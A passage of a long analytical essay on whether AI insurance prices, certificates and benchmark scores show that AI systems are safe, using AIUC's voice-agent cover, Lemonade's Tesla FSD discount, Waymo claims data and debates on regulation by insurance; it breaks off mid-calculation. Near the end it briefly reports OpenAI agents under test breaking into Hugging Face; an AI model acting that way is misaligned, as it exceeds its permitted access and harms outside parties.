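ElevenLabs' policy, announced in February 2026, covers voice agents and relies on the AIUC-1 certificate and its adversarial tests. AIUC's announcement describes the test results as the "empirical risk profile" that insurers need, but leaves out most of the information a customer would need to judge the cover.

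| Term | What AIUC announced | What a hospital would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Losses covered | Actions of agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy, such as giving incorrect information | Whether cover includes injuries to patients |
| Policyholder | ElevenLabs "rolled-out" the policy | Whether the hospital could make a claim |
| Insurer | "Leading insurers" | Which ones |
| Premium | Nothing | How much the risk costs to insure |
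| Limit and deductible | Nothing | How much of a loss the insurer would pay |
| Exclusions | Nothing | Which failures the policy leaves out |

Companies often keep such terms private, partly because a known limit can attract larger legal claims. But outsiders who don't know the terms cannot check the statement by AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, that insurers are "so confident" in the certification that they offer cover. The limit matters most here, because an insurer that risks only a small sum doesn't need to be very confident. If a single $50 million limit covered all three million agents on ElevenLabs' platform, it would amount to about $17 per agent.

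Suppose a hospital's agent on this platform tells a patient to stop taking a blood thinner, and the patient has a stroke and sues. Even if the hospital can claim, the insurer may need to know whether the mistake came from ElevenLabs' software, the hospital's instructions or the underlying language model. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses caused by failures of the underlying model, because one such failure could affect thousands of policyholders. To apply that exclusion, a claims adjuster might have to rerun the conversation on the model alone. Trout and colleagues concede that the cause is often impossible to identify without proper logs.

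### How policy terms remove harm from the price

Policy limits for AI risks are low compared with the largest possible losses. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, puts Munich Re's maximum cover for AI errors at $50 million. Trout and colleagues give the same figure as the highest limit available for standalone AI policies. A single lawsuit can seek more than twice that limit. Wolf River Electric, a solar company, is suing Google for more than $110 million over false statements in an AI-generated search summary.

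Suppose that an AI system has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, and that its policy limit is $50 million. The expected harm is

0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million a year,

but the insurer's expected payment is

0.001 × $50 million = $50,000 a year.

Before expenses and other charges, the price therefore reflects 0.5% of the expected harm. If the developer halves the chance of disaster, expected harm falls by $5 million a year, but the insurer's expected payout falls by only $25,000. If the developer instead reduces the size of the disaster from $10 billion to $100 million, the insurer saves nothing, because it would still pay the full $50 million.

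A less dangerous system can even cost more to insure. All three systems below have a $50 million limit and no deductible.

| System | Yearly chance of harm | Size of harm | Expected harm | Insurer's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | $10 billion | $10 million | $50,000 |
| B | 0.1% | $50 million | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| C | 1% | $10 million | $100,000 | $100,000 |

An insurer would charge the same for A and B, although A's expected harm is 200 times as large. It would charge about twice as much for C as for A, although C's expected harm is a hundredth of A's.

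Exclusions reduce the insurer's share further. If 60% of system A's possible disasters would start with a failure of the underlying model, and the policy excludes those, the expected payment falls to $20,000.

Some harm also leads to no payment because no court would award compensation for it. Victims may be unable to prove what caused their loss, or the law may not recognise the harm, as with a general loss of trust in what people read. If nobody could win a lawsuit over a quarter of the remaining disasters, the expected payment would fall to $15,000, or 0.15% of the expected harm.

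Higher coverage limits would make the price reflect more of the potential harm. Trout and colleagues think that private insurers could bear a catastrophe costing tens of billions of dollars at the low end, though with some strain. They also think a single company could get total cover in the billions by 2030 if the industry cooperates. This forecast comes from people who want to build that market, but it suggests that today's limits are low more because insurers are cautious than because the industry lacks money.

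### Failures that hit many policyholders at once

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 AI agents, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. It should expect to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, they will total more than $20 million in fewer than 1 year in 500.

Now suppose that all the agents use the same model and fail together. Expected claims are still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. It needs to have $1 billion available to pay those claims. If investors want a 10% annual return on that capital, it costs $100 million a year, or ten times the expected claims. The premium could therefore rise greatly even though no agent has become more likely to fail.

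Real AI systems lie between these extremes. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80% of the market for business access to models. A fault in one provider's model could affect many insurers' customers at once, as could an outage at a large cloud company, a flaw in a popular tool, or a court ruling that made AI companies liable for more kinds of harm. But many developers keep a backup model from another provider, and providers often patch faults quickly.

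Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. He was more worried about a failure in a widely used model that would lead to thousands of claims at once.

Correlated failures make insurance prices harder to interpret as signs of safety. A reliable model that half the market uses could be more expensive to insure than an unreliable one with few users. The higher price would be reasonable, since a failure shared by many users would do more damage. But a hospital choosing between the two would be wrong to conclude from the price that the popular model gave worse advice.

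### Exclusions and silent cover in 2026

Many insurers have prepared to remove AI risks from ordinary policies. AI Central reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked US state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard liability cover. WR Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG told a regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately, so its request is weaker evidence of a retreat from insuring AI than some headlines suggested.

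Verisk, which writes standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Form CG 40 47 removes cover for both bodily injury and advertising injury (such as defamation in marketing), while Form CG 40 48 leaves bodily injury covered. In autumn, Verisk was considering further exclusions for AI agents. US regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' AI exclusion forms, according to Trout and colleagues, but approval does not show how many policies contain them.

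The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers may also narrow cover through definitions or application questions. A hospital could therefore lose cover without seeing a clause labelled "AI exclusion".

Other insurers are selling the missing cover. Munich Re's subsidiary HSB launched AI liability insurance for small businesses in March. QBE covers fines under the EU AI Act, but only for customers that can show they comply with the Act's governance rules. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It finds that insurers explicitly cover some losses, exclude others, and leave the rest to older policies that do not mention AI.

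Insurance that neither mentions nor excludes AI risk is called silent cover. If a hospital replaces its appointment clerks with an AI agent and its insurer never asks about the change, the premium stays the same and reflects no assessment of the agent. General liability insurers do not currently model or price AI risks, according to a Lockton Re and Armilla report described in Carrier Management (2026).

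Trout and colleagues' July 2026 report states that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent cover. The report took this figure from an Aon fact sheet, but PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) presented it as AIUC's finding. AIUC sells AI certification and insurance, and employs the report's lead author. Three other authors work for Aon, which earns money by arranging insurance, and several more work for insurers or AI developers. PYMNTS notes that some people in the industry call the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

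Most AI risk plausibly sits in older policies, since dedicated cover is new and limited. The exact share is less certain because insurers seldom record silent exposure separately. The figure also doesn't measure how large the risk is, only where it sits.

In autumn 2026, the broker Marsh urged insurers not to exclude AI, calling exclusions a "backward step" that would increase disputes. Marsh represents the companies that buy insurance, so it has an interest in broad cover. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic warned potential investors that losses from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of the whole insurance industry. In September, RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a mismatch between the rapid adoption of AI and a fragmented insurance market, and identified five ways AI could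 cause losses across several kinds of policy at once.

Insurance claims for AI losses are still modest. The insurer Allianz Commercial reported in November that AI would not rank among commercial insurers' top 20 causes of loss, according to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026). Allianz argues that the true exposure is larger, partly because insurers may record an AI loss as a cyber or product claim. This is a fair reason to distrust the low count, but it does not show how large the undercount is.

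### What a refusal to insure reveals

Insurers can refuse to cover a system because they think it is dangerous, but they also refuse risks they cannot measure or afford. The Geneva Association, an insurance research body, checked generative AI against a standard list of conditions that make a risk insurable. It found that the main problems were the size of the largest possible loss, the size of the average loss, and the gap between what applicants and insurers know.

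That gap can make an insurer turn away a safe vendor. Suppose careful vendors have expected claims of $10,000 a year, careless ones have $50,000, and the two groups are equally common. An insurer that cannot tell them apart would have to charge every vendor at least $30,000 a year to cover expected claims. Many careful vendors would refuse to pay three times their expected claims, leaving the insurer with mostly careless customers and a loss. An insurer that foresees this may not offer cover to either group.

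An insurer's refusal to cover an AI system is evidence that the system is dangerous only if insurers refuse dangerous systems more often than safe ones. An insurer that excludes all AI refuses safe and dangerous systems alike, so its refusal to cover a hospital's telephone agent should not change the hospital's opinion of that agent. Suppose a specialist insurer tests each agent and refuses 60% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. Its refusal multiplies the odds of danger by six, so a hospital that thought its agent had a 50% chance of being dangerous should raise its estimate to about 86%.

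A blanket exclusion still suggests that insurers do not expect to earn enough from covering AI as a whole, given what they know and the capital they would need. Anthropic's warning is similar evidence about the largest possible losses, though companies that sell shares have a legal incentive to disclose even remote dangers. Neither the exclusion nor the warning shows how likely a disaster is.

A hospital should ask the vendor whether any insurer has refused to cover the agent, and whether that insurer tested it first. If the insurer covers similar agents but refused this one because of its test results, the hospital has a good reason to consider a different agent. If the insurer excludes all AI, the hospital has learned mainly that it may have to pay for the agent's mistakes itself.

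## Whether insurance prices follow safety

A hospital that finds an insurer willing to cover its AI telephone agent may take a low price as a sign that the agent is safe. People who trust such prices usually believe either that prices reveal risk, because an insurer that underestimates it loses money, or that insurance reduces risk, because an insurer can push its customers to take more care. Either could be true without the other. An insurer could price a dangerous system accurately without making it any safer. Another could charge all its customers the same price but still reduce risk by refusing to cover anyone who skips a basic precaution.

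There are too few insurance claims over telephone agents to test the first idea. Cars with self-driving software are a better test because cars crash often and insurers count the crashes.

### Half price for miles that a Tesla drives

In January 2026 the New York insurer Lemonade announced that it would charge Tesla owners about 50% less per mile while the car's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software was steering, Carrier Management reported. FSD works on city streets as well as highways, but the driver must watch the road and stay ready to take over. Lemonade first offered the discount in Arizona and had extended it to six states by November.

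The saving on a whole policy is smaller than 50%. Lemonade charges a base rate plus a fee for each mile, and only the fee falls, as IBTimes UK's *Tesla Drivers Get 50% Insurance Cut* explains. Suppose that the base rate is $40 a month, the fee is 6 cents a mile, and a customer drives 1,000 miles, 900 of them with FSD on. The bill falls from $100 to

40 + 100 × 0.06 + 900 × 0.03 = $73.

Lemonade gets its data from Tesla by connecting to the car's computer, and can see which miles the software drove. Other insurers previously had no access to this data, according to Electrek's *Lemonade launches Tesla FSD insurance with 50% discount*, so Lemonade is unlikely to have had a long claims record for FSD miles when it set the price. Recamara (2026), in *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado*, writes that the discount rests on Lemonade's interpretation of Tesla's own safety data. Lemonade's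 chief financial officer, Tim Bixby, has called the 50% "really our number". Both accounts can be true if Lemonade did its own analysis of Tesla's figures.

Tesla reports one accident per 6.36 million miles with FSD or its simpler Autopilot system, compared with a US average of one per 702,000 miles. If those rates were comparable, the software would prevent 89% of accidents. Lemonade evidently did not accept that figure, with good reason. The national average includes old cars without modern safety features, while Lemonade's discount is open only to Teslas with recent hardware. Drivers also choose when to switch the software on.

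That choice alone could produce a large difference. Imagine that people crash once per million miles on easy roads and four times per million on hard ones, and that FSD makes no difference to either rate. If 90% of FSD miles are on easy roads but only 30% of other miles are, the crash rates per million miles are

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 with FSD, and
0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1 without it.

FSD miles would have 58% fewer crashes, so an insurer would be right to charge much less for them, even though the software would not have caused the reduction. A price can therefore accurately reflect the risk per mile and still mislead buyers about the safety of the system.

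### The driver behind the discount

Shai Wininger, Lemonade's president, told Reuters that the 50% reflects the improvement in a driver who uses the technology, "not that technology driving by itself". The insured risk therefore includes a person who may prevent the software's mistakes or make others. Campbell (2026) reports in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* that federal investigators found a driver had overridden FSD in one fatal crash. Anyone comparing crash rates has to decide whether to count such a crash as human driving or against FSD. Counting every crash after an override as human driving would exclude from FSD's record even those where the driver was trying to correct the software, while counting them all against FSD would attribute human errors to it.

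Customers may also change how they drive once they have the discount. Wininger said in March that half of Lemonade's FSD customers used it for 90% to 100% of their driving, according to Tesla North's *50% of Tesla FSD Users on Lemonade Insurance are Now Fully Autonomous* (2026). This should worry an insurer a little, because the discount makes FSD cheaper to use on hard roads where people might otherwise have driven themselves. Data from drivers who used FSD selectively may be a poor guide to the risk of insuring drivers who use it for nearly everything and pay less attention.

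Tesla's own insurer priced FSD very differently from Lemonade, based on much the same facts. In January it offered customers who used FSD for at least half their miles a discount of up to 10% on certain parts of their cover. Musselwhite (2026), in *Tesla’s FSD insurance could pose competitive risk to Lemonade*, reports that it had dropped this separate discount by March. Tesla's insurer now rewards FSD use only if it improves the customer's Safety Score, which counts events such as hard braking. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought this was safer for the insurer than Lemonade's approach, which assumes the same benefit however and wherever a customer uses FSD.

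Lemonade gave a 50% discount for the software, while Tesla, the company with the most data, gave none. Lemonade may still have been right, because Tesla's insurer spent $1.15 on claims and expenses for every dollar of premium in 2025 and had little room for discounts. But when two informed insurers price the same software so differently, neither price is a reliable measure of its safety.

### Reading the price as a verdict

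Many commentators treated the discount as validation of FSD's safety. Enderle (2026) called it "the ultimate third-party validation" and declared the argument over FSD essentially settled, since insurers "don't gamble on 'hype'". The trade magazine Insurance Business drew the same conclusion in its headline, *Your Tesla is a safer driver than you are says insurer*. Phillips (2026) was more measured in *Why One Insurer Is Charging Half Price for Every Mile a Tesla*, describing Lemonade as grading Elon Musk's safety claims in dollars but adding that Lemonade will have to pay if the model is wrong.

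That is the best argument for trusting the price, but its strength depends on how much Lemonade would lose if the price were wrong. Bixby said in the summer that the number of customers was still quite small, according to StatementDog's *Lemonade Inc (LMND) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the company's call with investors. Suppose customers pay $5 million a year for FSD miles and FSD turns out to make no difference. Lemonade should have charged $10 million, so the mistake costs it about $5 million. It spent $64 million on winning customers in the second quarter alone. Lemonade could treat a loss of that size as a small marketing expense and raise its rates once the claims came in.

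Some of the savings behind Lemonade's low prices apply to every mile a customer drives, so they don't explain why it charges less for FSD miles. The link to Tesla's computers saves the cost of making and shipping a tracking device, as Dealership Guy (2025) reports. Lemonade also spends 5% of premiums on handling claims, compared with an industry average of about 9%.

The wish to attract Tesla owners is a better explanation. Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026) reports that Lemonade is seeking to capitalise on interest in the technology. Its chief executive, Daniel Schreiber, told investors that the company could price car insurance more aggressively than its competitors and take market share from them. Risk may still have fallen, but we would expect the same price whether Lemonade had found a large safety benefit or had found a modest one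 and wanted more customers.

Lemonade promised to cut prices further as Tesla's software became safer, and its models account for the software version. The advertised discount was still 50% in September. Individual rates may have changed even though the advertised discount did not, but outsiders cannot see them.

### What claims and crashes have shown since

On the summer call, an analyst asked Bixby how often FSD customers made claims and how large the claims were. He replied that it was "awfully early" and that Lemonade had released no real data, though trends were positive. In November, Wininger called the pricing model's early results encouraging. His evidence, according to Benzinga's *Lemonade Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), was that Tesla owners who asked for a quote were about 2.2 times as likely to buy as other car customers. This figure reflects demand for cheap insurance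 and gives no information about crashes.

Even a truthful early claims report could be hard to interpret. Suppose customers had driven 5 million miles with FSD and made 10 claims, where ordinary drivers would have made 20. The 95% confidence interval for the true FSD claim rate would run from 8% to 76% below the ordinary rate. Serious injuries are much rarer than minor damage, so their rate would take far longer to assess.

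The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has meanwhile investigated FSD's failures. In October 2025 it opened an inquiry into about 2.88 million Teslas after reports that cars using FSD had run red lights or moved into oncoming traffic. By December it had identified at least 80 such cases. In March 2026 it stepped up a second investigation, covering about 3.2 million vehicles, into whether FSD detects when glare or dust has blinded its cameras. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that this followed nine crashes, one of them fatal.

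In October 2026 a Tesla drove into a closed section of a California freeway and seriously injured two police officers in a parked car. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. The investigators had not yet confirmed that FSD was on.

These cases cannot show that FSD is more dangerous than human driving, because NHTSA has counted failures but not the miles driven without them. They do show that an average price can conceal serious failures in particular conditions. A system could halve the number of minor collisions, which would justify a discount, and still fail badly on the few occasions when it drives into low sun.

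### Waymo's record of claims

Waymo's robotaxis provide better evidence because they carry passengers without a human driver and researchers have counted the claims against them. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024) examines liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. It compares them with the reinsurer Swiss Re's records of human drivers, adjusted for where the robotaxis drove. Those records cover more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles.

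| Kind of claim | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to property | 78 | 9 | 88% |
| Injury to people | 26 | 2 | 92% |

The reductions were 86% and 90% in a comparison with newer cars, which have more safety technology. There were only two injury claims, so the true figure is uncertain, but even the highest figure compatible with them, about seven, would be 72% below the 26 expected.

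Employees of Waymo and Swiss Re wrote the study, and Waymo benefits from the result. Claims are also an imperfect measure of harm, because they depend on whether people seek compensation and how a company settles. Twenty-five million miles is too short a distance to measure deaths, since the US average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles would mean only about 0.3 deaths over that distance.

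Despite these limits, the study is much stronger evidence than Lemonade's discount. A price set in advance reflects the insurer's forecast, costs, caution and desire to win customers, and an outsider cannot separate them. Claims record what happened over a known distance, and a reader can see how few there were and how much might be due to chance. The vehicles in the study also had no human driver who could have contributed to the result.

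Lemonade could provide similar evidence by publishing its FSD miles, the claims on them, and the same figures for miles those customers drove themselves on similar roads. Until then, its price mainly reflects what Lemonade expected.

### Cyber insurers and the careful customer

Cars are a favourable case for insurance prices following safety. AI companies are more like the customers of cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, because the technology changes quickly and past losses may not predict future ones.

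*Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined the documents in which insurers explain their prices to US state regulators. Methods varied widely, but insurers commonly started with a company's revenue or assets and adjusted for its industry and the amount of cover. Only some also adjusted for the company's security. Several insurers had little data on losses, and some had taken their prices from competitors or from other kinds of insurance.

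Such a price can keep an insurer profitable without helping buyers choose between companies. Suppose two firms have the same revenue, but one has a 1% yearly chance of a $5 million loss and the other has a 3% chance. If the insurer covers equal numbers of each and charges every firm $100,000 a year, premiums exactly cover expected claims. But a buyer would learn nothing about either firm's security from its premium. And if the riskier firm cut its risk to 1%, its expected claims would fall by $100,000 a year while its premium stayed the same.

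Cristian Trout, lead author of the July report on insuring AI agents, accepts that this happened but thinks cyber insurers have improved. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) writes that insurers used to depend on long annual questionnaires and now scan their customers' systems continuously for weaknesses. They have also agreed on some precautions that every customer must take, such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Where insurers enforce that rule, a company's cover is evidence that it takes the precaution, even if the price of the cover is uninformative.

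In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in a way that rewards developers for reducing risk. One difficulty is that a liability insurer loses money only when a customer has to pay compensation, not whenever the customer causes harm. Trout describes how, after some data breaches, cyber insurers supplied lawyers who kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This saved the insurer money, but the company lost a chance to learn what had gone wrong. Trout and his opponents agree that this is a serious problem, and he thinks only new laws on disclosure and liability can solve it.

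### The dispute over regulation by insurance

The obvious objection to the second idea, that insurance makes people safer, is moral hazard, which means that people have less incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss. A developer, for example, has less reason to prevent an accident if it knows its insurer will pay for it.

Ben-Shahar and Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can more than make up for this. An insurer has to work out which precautions are worth their cost, check whether customers take them, and investigate accidents, much as a regulator or court would. Defenders of this view point to insurers that enforced safety codes, paid for research or lobbied for stricter laws. Abraham and Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) with examples of insurers that set prices too low to gain customers, failed to cooperate with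 one another, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information.

Neither side claims that insurance always works or never does, so exchanging examples cannot settle much. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) tries to identify the conditions that determine whether it works. Trout completed the research with support from the Centre for the Governance of AI and another nonprofit. He has since joined AIUC, which would benefit from a larger insurance market.

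His framework begins with how careful a company would be without insurance. If a company would pay for all the harm it caused and judged the risk correctly, it would already take every precaution worth its cost, and insurance could only make it less careful. Insurance can reduce harm only if the company is already too careless for some other reason and the insurer corrects more carelessness than it creates.

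One reason for such carelessness is that a company may be judgment-proof, or unable to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a developer with $2 billion in assets has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. A safeguard costing $3 million a year would halve that chance and prevent $5 million of expected harm, so society should want it. Assume insurers charge exactly what they expect to pay in claims.

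| Developer's situation | What the developer gains from the safeguard each year |
|---|---|
| It could pay for all the harm | $5 million |
| Uninsured, and can lose only its $2 billion | $1 million |
| $50 million of cover, with a lower price for the safeguard | $1.025 million |
| $10 billion of cover, with the same price either way | Nothing |
| $10 billion of cover, with a lower price for the safeguard | $5 million |

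The developer buys the safeguard only in the first and last cases. Cover of $50 million, about the most that insurers now offer in a standalone AI policy, hardly changes its decision. Full cover is the best arrangement if the insurer can recognise the safeguard. Otherwise it is the worst, because the developer no longer has even its own assets at risk.

The developer would not choose full cover, because its expected loss without insurance or the safeguard is only $2 million a year. Full cover would cost $5 million with the safeguard, plus $3 million for the safeguard itself. A company that cannot pay for a disaster has little reason to insure the victims, so many proposals for regulation by insurance would make it legally compulsory.

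Trout gives several other reasons to expect too little care from leading AI developers. They are racing for a market in which the winner may take most of the profit. When one company pays for safety research, its competitors get much of the benefit. An accident at one developer could turn the public against all of them, as the Three Mile Island accident turned people against nuclear power, yet each would prefer that the others pay to prevent it. Governments might rescue a failing company. The developer most willing to rush ahead is also likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger.

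An insurer that covered the whole industry would see these costs differently. Trout compares it to a fire insurer that covers a whole street. A homeowner who builds in brick protects the neighbours too but gets no reward for that, while the insurer saves money on every house that doesn't burn.

He expects insurance to help least with small risks and with product accidents, where makers already have a reason to improve a bad product because it can drive customers away. The hospital's telephone agent is partly such a case. A hospital that learns of dangerous advice about blood thinners can change vendors, though a patient may be harmed before it finds out. Insurance should matter more for disasters that harm people who never dealt with the developer.

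### Nuclear power, terrorism and pandemics

Trout argues that insurers can price such disasters, contrary to what some people think, because they have done it before when they knew they were covering them. By the 1970s, US nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in 400 years of operating one reactor, while a government report estimated once in 20,000 years. For a fleet of 100 reactors, that means an incident every four years by the insurers' estimate and every 200 years by the government's. The insurers' estimate turned out to be the right order of magnitude.

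This is an impressive result for an industry with hardly any accidents to learn from, but it is a single comparison, and insurers only had to estimate how often incidents happen to get it right. They never had to cover the full cost of the worst incidents, because US law has capped the nuclear industry's liability since 1957.

Trout also gives insurers part of the credit for a later drop of more than tenfold in critical incidents at US nuclear plants. Insurers inspected the plants and rated their safety, but so did government inspectors, and there were no uninsured reactors for comparison, so the insurers' effect is hard to isolate. His workers' compensation example has the same problem. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after laws made employers responsible for injuries. Insurers' safety engineers probably helped, but factories were changing in many other ways.

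Insurers covered terrorism without thinking about the risk until the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost them $32.5 billion. A property owner's low premium in August 2001 was therefore no evidence that terrorism was unlikely. After the attacks, insurers limited or withdrew cover, and construction projects stalled because banks would not lend without it. The US government had to subsidise insurance. Trout expects something similar after a large AI accident, since most policies don't mention the risk or include a charge for it.

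Pandemics limit how closely insurance prices can follow safety. Trout cites an estimate that the coronavirus cost the United States about $16 trillion, nearly 500 times what insurers lost from the 11 September attacks. An insurer could estimate the chance of such an event quite well and still be unable to pay for it. The insurer would then be judgment-proof itself, with no financial reason to distinguish a $1 trillion disaster from a $16 trillion one.

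### Whether crude prices are good enough

Trout argues that insurance would discourage excessive deployment even if, as critics say, insurers cannot tell a careful AI developer from a careless one, because premiums would still rise with how widely a developer deploys its models. Those premiums would also make developers pay some of the cost of a future disaster now. He points out that cyber insurance became profitable with prices based on crude measures such as a company's size and sector.

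The argument is sound, but today's premiums are far too small for it to matter. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in revenue buys $50 million of cover at 5% of the limit. It would pay $2.5 million, or about 0.01% of revenue, which would not delay any release. With $10 billion of cover at 2%, it would pay $200 million, or 1% of revenue. A finance director would notice that, but it might not slow a company that hopes to dominate its industry.

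Crude prices also bring back one of the problems that Trout wants insurance to solve. He expects such prices to give the industry a stronger incentive to show that its technology is safe. But if five equal developers pay premiums based on the industry's total losses, one of them could spend $10 million on a precaution that cuts those losses by $20 million a year and see its premium fall by only $4 million. It would therefore wait for another developer to act. To prevent this, the insurer would have to recognise the precaution and reward the company that took it, or require every company to take it.

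Charging by activity can even increase that activity. Lemonade's discount rewards people for letting FSD drive more, which helps if FSD prevents crashes but makes the roads more dangerous if it doesn't. An insurer has to know which activity is safer to encourage the right one, so Trout's defence of crude pricing still depends partly on accurate pricing.

### A narrow mandate for catastrophes

Trout does not expect the market to produce the insurance he has in mind. Insurers that noticed the danger would exclude it from coverage, and large developers would insure themselves through captives, which are insurance companies owned by the firms they insure. A captive is not independent of the developer and moves money only within the same company.

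He prefers a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that the AI developers would own together. Each developer would pay according to its risk and how much it deployed, and the mutual would inspect its members and pay for shared safety research. If developers refused to form one, the government could require them to carry catastrophe insurance and have insurers provide it through a joint company. In nuclear power, a mutual covers some risks and a joint company covers others.

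The requirement would apply only to a few major developers, and only to the catastrophic losses that ordinary policies exclude. Trout thinks a broad requirement with low coverage limits would be worse, because it would create work for insurers without giving any of them a reason to study the worst outcomes. He would also ban captives and remove the need to prove negligence after a catastrophe, so that insurers would spend less on lawyers and more on prevention.

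Trout prefers insurance to licensed private verifiers, as does Gabriel Weil in the essay that LawAI republished. Trout argues that insurance already has experienced companies and established rules, while the alternatives would have to build both from scratch.

A mutual of AI developers would face difficulties that the nuclear mutual did not. Electricity companies mostly served separate regions, so they could share information about accidents without helping a rival. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard the details an inspector would most want to see. Trout argues that no single member would control the board, which would protect the mutual from one reckless developer. This arrangement would offer less protection if all the members wanted to release models quickly and avoid paying for inspections that slow them down. A joint company run by outside insurers would be more independent,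 though Trout expects its premiums to be higher and its relations with developers worse.

There would also be few customers to share the losses. Trout concedes that pooling does little for rare disasters, and says the benefit would come from giving the insurer a strong reason to study and prevent them. The coverage limit would have to be high enough to provide that reason, and the insurer would need enough money to pay claims up to it.

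Harm above the limit would still fall on somebody else. One objection Trout lists is that insurance might crowd out ordinary regulation. A legislature could reduce that risk by keeping the power to forbid a release even when an insurer was willing to cover it. It would then need evidence about the system besides the insurer's price.

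## What goes unexamined when proxies decide

A hospital or legislature that wants more than an insurer's price can also ask for a benchmark score, a certificate and a signed record of origin. Together, the four provide less assurance than they appear to, because they leave out many of the same things and often rest on the same evidence.

### The safety question in full

To judge whether an AI system is safe enough, someone has to work out whom it could harm, in which uses, how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Someone also has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For the hospital's telephone agent, a full answer might be that it wrongly tells 1 patient in 200,000 to stop taking a blood thinner, that a few of those patients will have a stroke, and that patients who speak little English face a higher risk. The medical director might have accepted that risk because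 human clerks made the same mistake more often.

| Proxy | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | How often the model failed on listed prompts | Who makes such requests in use, and what a failure does to them |
| Certification mark | The applicant met a written standard within a stated scope | Whether the standard keeps harm to a tolerable level |
| Provenance seal | Where a file or output came from | Whether it is harmful |
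| Premium | What the insurer expects to pay, plus its costs and profit | Harm above the policy limit, or for which nobody can claim |

Yu and colleagues, who reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, built a small one of their own to show how much a score can omit. They tested how chatbots respond to US teenagers with mental-health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. Yu and colleagues then estimated the burden of potential harm, accounting for how many teenagers use each product, how severe each scenario was and how far the answers fell short. The estimate was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol as for Claude Sonnet 5, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT.

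These are rough estimates of exposure, and Yu and colleagues did not observe actual harm. Their AI grader also agreed exactly with an expert on only 77% of 30 sampled answers. Still, the example shows that while the 12.5% may be enough for a parent choosing a chatbot, a regulator setting priorities also needs to know how many people are exposed.

Readers also often can't tell from a score who decided what counts as harm. Only 79 of the 210 benchmarks explicitly tie their definitions or measures to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Insurance prices are biased differently, because insurers count harm only when it leads to a payment.

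### What all four tend to miss

People outside the contract have little influence over benchmark scores, certification marks or insurance prices. When a hospital buys an AI system, for example, the vendor pays for the certificate, the hospital asks to see it, and the patient may never hear of it. Liability insurance does compensate outsiders, but only those who can prove their case.

Rare catastrophes also go unexamined. Tests of ordinary size are too small to detect them, and insurance prices leave out most of their cost because policies cap what the insurer pays.

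A developer may never need a proxy for systems it uses only internally, because no customer will ask for one. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, so a certificate on its commercial products would not have protected Hugging Face.

Company decisions are harder still to observe. A certifier can confirm that a developer has a procedure for approving releases without judging whether the developer was right to approve a particular model. Outsiders may also want to know whether managers overruled the safety team, or how much computing power the company gave to safety research, but they can't learn either from a benchmark score.

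Finally, a vendor can change a system after the assessment. Some schemes deal with this better than others. AIUC repeats its tests every quarter, for example, while many published benchmark results simply stay online.

Benchmark developers can at least warn users about such gaps, but Yu and colleagues found that developers specified the risks not covered for only 72 of the 210 benchmarks.

### One test counted three times

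A buyer might hope that several imperfect signs will make up for one another's weaknesses. This works only if they rest on separate evidence.

Suppose that half of all telephone agents are safe. A vendor's agent has passed a safety test, holds a certificate and has insurance at a low price. Each of these signs is four times as likely for a safe agent as for an unsafe one: 80% of safe agents have it, compared with 20% of unsafe ones. If the three signs are independent, the odds that the agent is safe rise from even to

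1 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or 98.5%.

Now suppose that the certifier awards the certificate to every agent that passes the test, and the insurer gives the low price to every agent with the certificate. Once the buyer knows the test result, the other two signs add nothing, because safe and unsafe agents that passed are equally certain to have them. The odds are only

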